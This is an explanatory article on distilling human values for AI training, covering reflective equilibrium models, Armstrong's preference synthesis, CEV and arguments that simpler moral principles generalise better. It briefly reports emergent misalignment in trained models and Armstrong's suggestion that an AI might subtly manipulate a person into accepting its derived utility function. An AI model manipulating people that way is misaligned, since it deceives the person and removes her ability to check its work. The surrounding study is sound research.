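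Armstrong and Mindermann also hold, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation must include the size of each bias. For instance, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what people pay, but the explanation must add how much of it counts as a mistake. Observers disagree about such things, as when Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

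This part of the argument could be wrong. The shortest program that predicts the man's behaviour may well compute what he wants and then where he makes mistakes, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as short as the absurd ones. Even then, developers could not rely on simplicity to pick out his values.

Measuring simplicity differently doesn't seem to help much. If developers also penalise computing time, the indifferent explanation still scores well, because it takes barely longer to run than the policy. If they penalise only complicated rewards, it scores even better, since no reward is simpler than zero for everything. Penalising only complicated planners favours the perfectly rational and anti-rational explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated doesn't rule out absurd explanations either, because someone could use one for half of all situations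 and another for the rest.

A person's internal reasoning could also be evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be calling because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which motive she had by seeing whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's manner. But they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

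### Distilling values from stated judgements

Developers who infer values from behaviour need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Developers can't get them from observation. People evidently share some of them, since they judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree.

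Values regularisation also makes such an assumption by starting from stated judgements, because answering a question is itself behaviour. The woman who condemned 94 lies could be a perfect contrarian who approves of all 94 and always reports the reverse. Nobody would believe this, but no number of further verdicts could refute it. Once developers assume that she mostly means what she tells them, they can ignore that possibility and use simplicity to choose between "do not lie" and "do not lie, except to save a life", a choice on which the theorem has no bearing.

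It matters again when developers ask which of her verdicts are mistakes. Loyalty and bias explain her verdict on her friend's lie equally well, and asking her which it was may not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and another study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

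### Whether learned concepts rule out absurd rewards

One reader of the blog post in which Armstrong presented the theorem thought the theorem mattered little in practice. The reader had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning, but according to the anti-rational explanation, they would rather have used it for self-harm. The reader thought this one example was enough to rule out that explanation and many others. Developers can also rule out absurd descriptions of people's values by asking those people to approve or reject them.

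Armstrong agreed that any one absurd reward is easy to reject. But each rejection gives at most one bit of information, and a vast number of wrong rewards simpler than the right one would remain. He thought that developers who kept adding examples until only the right reward was left would in effect have written that reward by hand.

A language model that has absorbed millions of human explanations of human behaviour will assume that someone with a knife in a kitchen is making food, without anyone having to write a rule for it. Its concepts make sensible explanations short to express and absurd ones long. The theorem still holds, because the model took its normative assumptions from the people who wrote the text. But such a model probably won't mistake a person for a contrarian when developers use it to distil values.

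The model helps less where people disagree. Some would call the man with the cake weak-willed, while others would say he likes cake and feels obliged to apologise for it. Human writing contains both views, so a model that has learnt from it can express either easily.

### The argument that learnable values must have few dimensions

Each extra dimension of a person's values is one more thing to learn. Gunnar_Zarncke's January 2026 post, *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, argues that people's values can be learnt only because they have few dimensions. The post claims that evolution, which works through small genetic changes, could adjust behaviour only if motivation passed through a few narrow channels in the brain.

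The post's figures come from a formula by Abbeel and Ng, who studied how a program can learn a task by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. For driving, these might include whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in. The program estimates how often each feature occurs when the expert drives, then looks for a way of driving that produces the same averages. If it matches them, it does as well as the expert whatever the weights are, so it never has to discover the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward will fall short of the expert's by at most ε if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

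m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 to about 100. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21.2 billion |

Going from ten features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 177 in both rows, which the post rounds to 200. The post concludes from the largest figure that "we are doomed" if human values are complex.

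The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail. In one of their experiments, a program learnt to move around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this case at the same ε and δ, but the program came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to imitate each of five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible.

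The tolerance is also much stricter than the post suggests. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount. Total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the maximum reduces the requirement to about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000, at either value of γ.

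The weaker claim that fewer dimensions make learning easier still holds. When Abbeel and Ng gave the program a list of which grid features carried reward, it needed fewer demonstrations. But the formula covers only performance in the expert's own environment, with features that someone has already identified. Developers working on human values would have to find the features first, and they care most about performance in new environments.

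Many dimensions can be manageable if they are related. *The blessing of dimensionality* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that measurements in realistic problems have a structure, as with the brightness of light at 100 neighbouring wavelengths. Statisticians can group related measurements, and each added measurement then gives them more data about its group. The woman's attitudes to lying may be related in the same way. Her verdicts on lies to patients are evidence of how she would judge lies to dying relatives, so developers could estimate both together and let them differ a little. This would simplify her values while still accounting for the daughter at the bedside.

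### Why few dimensions need not mean a short description

One reader of Gunnar_Zarncke's post cited research on emergent misalignment as further support. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the change. The reader inferred that the model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

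Another reader objected that such a direction points to goodness without describing it. The direction shows how the model rates whatever it is considering on a scale it already has, and its numbers mean nothing without the rest of the model. A model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but sending an alien a single 16-bit number would not explain elephants to it.

The first reader accepted much of this but proposed a different upper limit. A model with eight billion parameters fits into about eight gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it knows, so the approximation can't take up more than that. That limit is very loose, about four billion times the size of the 16-bit number. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Abbeel and Ng's k. If developers used "how good the outcome is" as their only feature, k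 would be one, but all the difficulty would be in computing that feature.

Values can likewise be more complex than whatever produces them. A reader of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarised an argument that the human genome is small, so the inborn sources of our values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector. This limit applies only to what people don't learn from their surroundings. Two children born with the same simple liking for approval, one raised in a monastery and the other in a circus, will grow up to value very different things, and a description of their adult values would have to include much of what each learnt there.

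## Procedures for distilling values

A measure of simplicity lets developers compare two sets of values, but they still need a method for turning a person's judgements into a simpler set. Philosophers have long used one such method to work out their own views.

### Reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgements with principles that might explain them, and revises one or the other until they fit. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Nelson Goodman with first proposing the method as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics to defend his theory of justice.

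The woman in the earlier example holds that all lying is wrong, but she praised the man who lied to a killer. She is surer of her praise than of her principle, so she changes the principle to "do not lie, except to save a life". Then she remembers excusing a friend's lie, which the new principle condemns. This time she keeps the principle and gives up her judgement that the lie was excusable, because she decides she was just being partial.

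According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls allowed judgements at every level of generality, from particular cases to general claims. So "all lying is wrong" is a judgement if a person actually holds it, and it is also a principle if someone proposes it as a representation of her outlook.

This description does not specify whether to revise the principle or the judgement when the two conflict. Critics have complained that the method is therefore too permissive to be of any use.

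### Scoring an equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered this complaint by turning the method into a computer program. They represent a topic as a fixed list of statements with logical links between them. A person accepts some statements, rejects others and leaves the rest open. A theory is a consistent set of statements from the same list, which serve as its principles. The program scores her judgements and her theory together:

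Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to one. Beisbart and colleagues mostly used 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Each of the three measures has the form 1 − x², where x is a different fraction:

- Account is how well the theory fits her current judgements. To get x, count one point for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted. Then divide by N, the number of statements on the list, counting a statement and its negation once.
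- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of statements that the theory entails, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness is how close she stays to her starting judgements. Here x is the number she has dropped or reversed, divided by N. New judgements cost nothing.

The weight αS plays the same role as λ in the curve-fitting formula. But a statistician fitting a curve leaves the data unchanged, while this person may also revise her judgements, as if the gardener could erase any measurement that missed the line. Only faithfulness discourages such revisions, and with a weight of 0.10 its effect is small.

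### Which judgement goes first

Suppose the woman starts with five judgements:

- The salesman who lied about a car's brakes did wrong.
- The applicant who lied about having a degree did wrong.
- The husband who lied about an affair did wrong.
- The man who lied to the killer did right.
- The daughter who lied to comfort her dying mother did right.

There are two candidate principles. "Lying for your own benefit is wrong" entails the first three judgements, and "lying to save a life is right" entails the one about the man. Neither entails the judgement about the daughter, but the program lets any statement serve as a principle, so the woman can account for that judgement by making it a principle too. With five judgements and two candidate principles, N is 7.

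The table gives the total score for three possible outcomes as αS rises. The other two weights stay in the ratio 3.5 to 1, as in the published settings.

| Her theory | Judgements she drops | αS = 0.05 | αS = 0.20 | αS = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles, plus the verdict on the daughter | None | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.955 |
| Both principles | The daughter | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| "Lying for your own benefit is wrong" | The daughter and the man | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.992 |

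No other combination of judgements and theory scores higher at these weights. She keeps all her judgements until αS reaches about 0.08, when she drops the one about the daughter. At about 0.33 she also drops the one about the man.

The judgement about the daughter is dropped first because keeping it takes an extra principle that explains no other judgement. The principle about saving lives is almost as narrow, since it explains only one judgement. How firmly the woman holds each judgement doesn't affect the result. At the published weights, she gives up her praise for the man who lied to a killer, which may be the judgement she is surest of. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more committed to some judgements than to others. They say weights for this would be easy to add, but they left them out to limit the number of adjustable settings.

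She ends up with no view about the man or the daughter, rather than condemning them, so an AI trained on the result would have no guidance on whether to lie to a killer.

The result also depends on who writes the list of statements. Someone could add "lying for your own benefit is wrong and lying to save a life is right" as one statement, which would let the woman keep the man without losing any systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles off the list, but then whoever writes the list decides what counts as complicated.

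The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. A higher weight on faithfulness does keep people closer to where they began, but in the example, the published weights let them move too far.

### Whether different starting points converge

The program picks the best theory for the current judgements, then the best judgements for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the process always ends. It can still end short of the highest score, because each step changes only the theory or only the judgements. On a topic with seven statements, 95% of 500 random starting points led to a highest-scoring result. In a test that varied the weights instead, the figure was 88%.

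Some starting points have more than one best result. In one of their examples, a person's judgements fit two incompatible principles equally well, and the program picks one at random. The job candidate whose preferences ran in a circle would pose the same problem, since the three repairs are equally good.

Later simulations tested whether people with different starting points end up agreeing. They used 13,000 randomly generated topics, with two random starting points for each. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting point led to exactly one fully coherent result, and in 648 of those pairs (27%), the two results were identical. Only 7% of the pairs of starting points were logically compatible, compared with 31% of the pairs of results. Statement by statement, though, the results were typically only slightly more alike than the starting points.

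The same simulations also ran from every possible starting point on 30 topics. Typically, about 870 starting points reached full coherence, and they led to only 22 different results. Those results could still differ a great deal, since on every topic each statement appeared in at least one result and its negation in another.

Results were more often compatible when systematicity had a high weight, presumably because fewer theories were then attractive. Supporters of values regularisation might welcome this, since simplifying people's values would make them easier to reconcile. But people can converge on a theory because it is simple, even if it leaves out something they all care about, such as the daughter. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right to leave her out.

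Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, were more pessimistic about convergence. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone invents a new thought experiment. When a principle clashes with an intuition about a case, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions to it. The simulated people tended to diverge, and could do so even if they started with the same principles and shared many intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made modelling choices that favoured convergence, so they expect real people to find it harder to converge.

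They warn against directly comparing their model with the earlier one, because the two represent different versions of the method. But developers who collect judgements over months would be in a position more like theirs. Two teams could distil different values from the same woman if they asked her the same questions in a different order.

These results are also hard to generalise. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the 2021 model and found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of statements. They drew no general conclusion about which version performs best.

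### Armstrong's synthesis

In Stuart Armstrong's procedure, an AI does the work of reconciling a person's values. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he wanted to resolve those values completely, into a single reward function. He aimed for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, because he thought elegance had spoilt earlier attempts. Some of those attempts, like the theory that only pleasure matters, were complete but ignored vast parts of what people value. Others, like the many papers on trolley problems, thoroughly analysed a tiny part of the problem.

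His example is a man who loves bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI estimates a weight for each value, and an endorsement, which is how far the value approves or disapproves of a given reward. It multiplies the two and adds up the results. If bacon comes out at 3 and slimness at 2, the AI maximises

3 × bacon + 2 × slimness

and looks for the best compromise. Now suppose the man also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight". This can reduce the 2 to zero but no further, since not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

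Some of the man's values may not exist yet. For example, he has never thought about liposuction, and he might oppose it if he first hears that "lazy people can cheat" with it but favour it if he first hears that "efficient people can optimise" with it. Armstrong would average over possible futures in which the man forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI. Armstrong admits that the definition of these futures is vitally important and that he hasn't finished it.

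When values can also reduce each other's weight, the result depends on the order in which the AI considers them. Suppose the man's love of bacon and his wish to be slim each have a weight of 1, and each would reduce the other's weight by 1. If the AI starts with bacon, the weight of slimness falls to zero, so it can no longer reduce the weight of bacon. If the AI starts with slimness, the reverse happens. Armstrong proposes averaging over every possible order, which gives each value a weight of ½. This is fair, but the number of orders grows quickly, and ten values already have more than 3.6 million.

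Armstrong's 2019 research agenda developed this into a longer procedure:

1. The AI collects partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. Each preference compares situations that differ in one respect, and has a weight for how strongly she feels.
2. It groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations. Preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight.
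3. It uses her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them.
4. It puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up into a utility function.

A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. A vague wish to be more respectable needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Contradictory preferences also don't always require a choice between them. Armstrong suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

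The agenda treats simplicity as one more thing a person may want. She can ask for simple preferences to count for more, but she can't require the final utility function to be simple. Armstrong expected philosophers to end up with tidier values than other people because they care more about tidiness. The procedure would remove preferences that rest on false beliefs, but he didn't expect it to make anyone morally better, and a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted.

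He wanted a utility function mainly for its stability. He thought people's values would soon settle into some fixed form anyway, and that it was safer to construct a stable set than to let an unstable one drift.

### Trying it on a robot

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the agenda to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot cares which bin each object goes in. It also has weaker preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, and two meta-preferences: that cubes and eggs should be treated symmetrically, and that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

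The meta-preference about the bins outweighs each of the conveyor-belt preferences, so it reduces them to zero. The meta-preference about symmetry is weaker, so it brings the robot's preferences about cubes and eggs closer together without making them match. Both simplify the robot's values, and the strength of each meta-preference plays the role of λ. A person with a strong wish for consistency could lose many weaker preferences in the same way, including ones she didn't have in mind when she expressed the wish.

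The example also shows a problem with filling gaps in preferences. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. To compare them, the procedure gives the two groups of outcomes the same average value. Some positions on the belt then score higher than the floor, although none of the robot's preferences support this. The post acknowledges that these values look odd, and in this case the robot's meta-preference removes them. A person may have no meta-preference that corrects the mistake.

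### Objections to the agenda

The main published criticism, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, is sympathetic to the project but objects that it relies on too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then got better results from much larger models that learned the features themselves. The critic suspected that value learning would go the same way, and that the step of eliciting partial preferences hid much of the difficulty.

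The critic also distrusted meta-preferences. People often propose rules for reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if followed, so the critic trusted the result less with each further level of such reasoning. This seems a serious problem for the agenda, because meta-preferences are supposed to correct a person's other preferences. The woman may sincerely say that her values should be consistent without having noticed what she would have to give up to make them so.

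One commenter replied that the real problem was generalisation, which researchers have to solve anyway to build advanced AI. The commenter suggested that an AI could find every reasonable way to extend a person's values, construct cases where these extensions disagree, and ask the person about those cases until few extensions remain. The critic doubted that people could answer reliably about unfamiliar futures. The method would still help with ordinary lies, where the person's answers are probably good evidence.

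Another reader doubted that step 2 was feasible. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having them, and didn't see how standard machine learning could help. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this yet. He thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier part of the agenda, on how the symbols in a person's mind refer to things in the world.

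The procedure can also find values where there are none. A reader of the 2018 post imagined a man called John who chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to rely on assumptions that most people share, and would probably classify John as something like a "crazy basic human". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect incommensurable values. Their objection applies here too, since adding weights puts every value on one scale.

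Finally, many people would reject any utility function that a machine told them was theirs. Armstrong suggested letting the person help construct it. He also suggested that the AI might subtly manipulate her into accepting it if the result was safe enough. A commenter pointed out that she would trust the AI less if she found out. Manipulation would also remove one of the few checks on the procedure, because her refusal may be a sign that the AI has left something out.

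### Coherent extrapolated volition

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. This isn't yet a usable procedure, because it doesn't specify how to compute the result. Developers would need to predict how someone's mind would change over years of thinking she will never do. They would have to decide which changes count as learning and which as damage, in what order she hears the arguments, and when she has thought long enough. Any of these decisions could change the result, and nobody could check the result against the person's actual reflections. Armstrong thought his 2018 method could take the first steps towards this extrapolation by including futures in which a person changes herself as she wishes. But his warning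 about giving too much weight to philosophical consistency covered this kind of extrapolation too.

### Control, order and losses

| | Formal reflective equilibrium | Armstrong's synthesis | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the weight on simplicity? | Whoever chooses αS | The person, through her meta-preferences, within limits set by the designers | Nobody directly; it depends on what people would want after reflection |
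| Does the order of steps matter? | Sometimes, especially when cases arrive one at a time | Averaging removes the effect in the 2018 version; the 2019 version works down from higher levels | Probably, but nobody has specified the steps |
| Can people inspect the losses? | Yes, as a list of dropped judgements | Partly, as reduced weights | Not in any reliable way |

Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should choose αS. The method itself might set the value, it might vary with the topic, or each person might choose it. They note that letting each person choose makes the method's advice less specific and may make it seem arbitrary. But that freedom could be useful to developers, who could run the program at several values of αS and show the woman what she would lose at each. She could then stop them before they dropped the case of the man who lied to the killer.

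This would be harder with all 100 of her verdicts. She can accept, reject or leave open each statement, so seven statements allow 2,187 combinations, while 100 allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Developers could search only some of them, and couldn't be sure that a simpler theory required her to give up a judgement, because they might have missed a theory that kept it.

Losses are harder to see in Armstrong's synthesis, because a preference can keep some weight and still never affect a decision. If sympathy for the dying has a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 10, the utility function includes both, but the AI may condemn every comforting lie the daughter could tell. Developers would have to test the AI's choices as well as read the weights to find this out.

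## The argument that simpler values generalise better

Every procedure for distilling values can discard judgements that a person sincerely holds. The argument for accepting this loss has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's judgements are noisy evidence of something else, such as the moral truth or her own deeper values.
2. The noisier the evidence, the simpler the curve one should fit to it. Here the curve is a set of values.
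3. New situations follow the same underlying pattern as familiar ones.
4. So simpler values will do better in new situations than values that match every judgement.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians can show exactly when a simple model predicts better. Imagine that the gardener with the shaky hand repeats the ten days of measuring many times, with new errors each time, and fits a new curve each time. For any later day, the average squared error of the predictions has three parts:

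expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true height and the average of the predictions. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average. Noise comes from error in the measurement the gardener later uses to check the prediction, and no curve can reduce it. A simple curve usually has low variance because it can't bend to follow each new set of errors, but it has high bias if it can't match the true shape.

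Suppose the plant starts at 10 cm and grows exactly 2 cm a day. On days 1 to 10 the gardener records 13, 13, 16, 19, 20, 21, 25, 26, 27 and 30 cm, so six of the readings are wrong by 1 cm. The best-fitting straight line misses readings by up to 1.2 cm. A ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten adjustable coefficients, passes through all ten readings.

| | True height (cm) | Line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
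| Midway between days 5 and 6 | 21 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| Midway between days 9 and 10 | 29 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| Day 11 | 32 | 31.7 | −276 |
| Day 20 | 50 | 49.1 | −9.2 million |

In the middle of the data, the polynomial is off by less than a centimetre. But errors of a centimetre were enough to make it predict that the top of the plant would be nearly three metres underground one day past the end of the data, and 92 kilometres underground by day 20.

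The line does better here because the plant grows at a constant rate. A second plant grows more and more slowly until it stops at 50 cm on day 20. Its height on day x is 10 + 4x − 0.1x². On each of the first ten days, a straight line is on average no more than 1.2 cm from the true height, so the gardener could easily miss the bend. But on day 20 the line predicts about 70 cm. A quadratic, which has one more coefficient than a line, can match the bend.

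If the measurement errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the expected squared errors on day 20 are as follows, in square centimetres:

| | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plant, line | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Steady plant, quadratic | 0 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| Slowing plant, line | 408 | 3 | 1 | 412 |
| Slowing plant, quadratic | 0 | 80 | 1 | 81 |

For the steady plant, the line typically misses by 2 cm and the quadratic by 9 cm. For the slowing plant, the line misses by 20 cm and the quadratic still by 9 cm. The ninth-degree polynomial is useless for both plants, with a variance of about 200 trillion. So the example is a strong reason not to match every reading, but a much weaker reason to choose the simplest curve.

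### Moral intuitions as data

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to ethics. Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treats a person's intuitions about particular cases as the data and sets of moral principles as the curves. Two further ingredients are a model of how intuitions go wrong and a prior, meaning how plausible each set of principles seemed before anyone consulted intuitions about cases. The best principles are those with the highest product of

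prior × likelihood

where the likelihood is the probability of having these intuitions if the principles were true. Priors usually favour simpler principles.

The woman who judged 100 lies shows why more frequent errors favour simpler principles. "Do not lie, except to save a life" matches four more of her verdicts than "do not lie". Suppose the extra clause makes the first rule 1,000 times less plausible in advance. If she errs independently in 5% of her verdicts, each extra match multiplies the odds in favour of the rule with the exception by 95/5, or 19. Four matches multiply them by about 130,000, so that rule is favoured by about 130 to 1. If she errs in 20% of her verdicts, each match multiplies the odds by only four, and the flat ban is favoured by about 4 to 1. Raising the expected error rate has the same effect as raising λ.

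Hanson himself was questioning the intuition that health care is special, for instance that it is wrong to deny it to poor people even if one would deny them other things. He argued that two features make an intuition suspect: an origin in accidents of history and a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group. He thought intuitions about health care had both, because people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to allies. This evolutionary account is speculative, and he acknowledged that no such account was widely accepted, but the method doesn't depend on it. If some intuitions are suspect, one can fit principles to the more reliable ones and apply those principles to the cases where intuitions are suspect. Hanson noted that this might, but need not, lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall.

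### The simplest fit

Hanson later took the idea to its limit in a blog post, *Minimal Morality*. Moral intuitions vary with the framing of a question and between people and cultures, which suggested to him that they contain a lot of noise. He argued that someone who expects the errors to be very large should trust only the simplest and most consistent pattern, which is that it is usually fine for people to do things to get what they want. Millions of cases fit this pattern, such as picking up a pencil one has dropped or scratching an itch if nobody minds.

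Hanson derived from this pattern a standard close to preference utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more it gives people what they want. He thought it also accounted for much of the rest of morality. People usually defend "don't lie" by saying that lies hurt the deceived more than they benefit the liar, and they make exceptions when obeying the rule would stop many people getting what they want. So he expected that someone could trust intuitions much more than he did without having to depart far from the minimal rule.

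One reader doubted that the pencil was a moral case. This is a serious problem for the argument, because Hanson extends a pattern from cases where data are plentiful to cases where there are hardly any. In the first kind of case, nobody else cares what happens, so these cases give no evidence about what to do when people want incompatible things. Hanson replied that if an outcome is better the more each person wants it, economic efficiency follows by the usual arguments about changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. But most moral questions involve a loser. Settling them takes a further assumption about how to weigh one person's wants against another's, which the millions of cases like pencils and itches don't provide.

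### Counterexamples and exceptions

The philosopher Nick Beckstead used a similar approach to defend the unusual conclusion that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. Beckstead (2013) gives three reasons to distrust moral intuitions: people in the past accepted practices that now seem absurd, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors sway moral judgements, and philosophers have shown that some deeply held convictions contradict each other. He concludes that people should judge a moral theory by whole classes of cases and not reject it because of a few counterexamples. He also says they should be wary of an intuition that fits a known pattern of bias, even when they feel sure bias isn't the reason they hold it.

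Some philosophers would object that statistical methods don't apply to ethics because it isn't an empirical science. In *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Sevilla (2019) reports that Beckstead answers with the example of a student who wonders whether every differentiable function is continuous. She tests some differentiable functions and grows more confident as each one turns out to be continuous, although the question is purely mathematical.

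*Moral Overfitting* (Powers, 2024) applies the statistical term "overfitting" to ethics. Powers argues that ethicists often build models that take a description of a case and predict whether an act is right, and that they tend to add a condition when a model gives an unwelcome answer. Powers takes Immanuel Kant as an example. Kant's principle that everyone should treat people as ends, and never merely as means, makes no distinction between men and women. But Kant also accepted the then-common belief that a husband is superior to his wife. Adding this belief to the principle makes it fit the opinions of his time, but also makes it wrongly predict that unequal pay and unequal rights in public life are acceptable.

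Powers sees the same risk in the literature on runaway trolleys. In the original case, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. In a later case by Frances Kamm, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the redirected trolley will stop it only by hitting the one person. An ethicist who revises a principle to fit the tractor case may make it worse in every other case.

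Supporters of values regularisation can cite the example of Kant, where the simple principle was better than the one with an exception. But most people would want to keep the exception for saving a life, which also adds a condition to a simple principle. Powers recognises this difficulty and uses simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are otherwise equally good. *Moral Overfitting* proposes choosing the cases more carefully, preferring those that can be generated by a simple rule such as "harming one person to save many". This rule covers the original trolley case but perhaps not the tractor case.

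In the example of the 100 lies, this remedy might preserve the woman's verdict on the daughter who comforted her dying mother. It is only one verdict, but "lying to comfort the dying" is a simple rule that covers many cases, and developers could ask the woman about twenty of them. If she excused nearly all of them, her original verdict would no longer look like an accident. If her answers varied, developers would have a better reason to drop it.

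### How much complexity the data can support

In *Nonparametric Ethics*, a reply to Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that a simple model can predict better even when the truth is complicated, but he thought people have enough moral data to support more than a few short principles. Similarly, fitting a straight line to a thousand points, even noisy ones, may waste evidence. He also feared that people with only four commandments would use elaborate and error-prone reasoning to fit their real values into those four.

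A standard result in learning theory, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with a count of the possible rules, shows how the number of verdicts matters. Suppose developers choose each clause of a rule from a list of 1,000, and the lies the woman judged are a random sample of the lies she might meet. With 95% confidence, the rule's error rate on new lies will exceed its error rate in the sample by at most

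√(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n)

where n is the number of verdicts and M is the number of possible rules of that length. There are at most 1,000 rules with one clause and a million with two, so longer rules have a wider margin.

| Rule | Errors in the sample | Ceiling with 100 verdicts | Ceiling with 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | 6% | 29% | 13% |
| Do not lie, except to save a life | 2% | 32% | 11% |

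With 100 verdicts, the flat ban has the better guarantee. With 1,000 verdicts in the same proportions, the rule with the exception has the better guarantee, and with 10,000, adding a third clause for comforting the dying would improve it further. The ceilings are loose, but they support Yudkowsky's objection that the right amount of simplicity depends on how much evidence there is.

Yudkowsky's alternative was to judge a new case by similar ones, as the nearest-neighbours method does. The method predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at, say, the ten most similar points already observed. It assumes only that similar cases have similar answers. He saw equality before the law as an example. Laws can be complicated, but they have to treat similar cases alike, because people who could adapt the law to each defendant would favour their friends and relatives.

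Hanson answered that a huge amount of data can carry very little information if it is noisy. If a billion noisy points carried as much information as ten clear ones, one should fit a model with about ten parameters or average a hundred million neighbouring points. He thought the ten parameters would be easier for people to remember, explain to others and check whether others are following. This matters because much of morality consists of rules that people enforce on each other. Simple values would also be easier for developers to inspect before training an AI on them.

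The method of neighbours also needs a way to tell which cases are similar, and one reader pointed out that this already requires a moral view. Most people think "he was trying to kill me" makes a killing very different from other killings, while some societies have thought the same of "she was not a virgin". Developers who avoided simple principles would still have to put moral assumptions into their measure of similarity.

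### What judgements are evidence of

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote about errors in moral judgement, which suggests that there is something for the judgements to get wrong. A reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that without an objectively right answer there can be no error rate. He added that if the standard is just a person's own values, she can minimise error by declaring that whatever she does is right. Someone in the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply imagined adding "except for blacks" to the rule of equality before the law, and asked in what sense this would be an error.

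Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, examines what simplicity could be good for if there are no moral facts. The usual defence of simple theories assumes such facts. Suppose ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If each has its own separate explanation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong, and only one matches the facts. If a single feature explains all ten, and there are 20 candidate features, one possibility in 20 matches. The evidence then favours a single explanation by about 51 to 1, so a single explanation is more probable unless separate explanations were at least 51 times more plausible beforehand.

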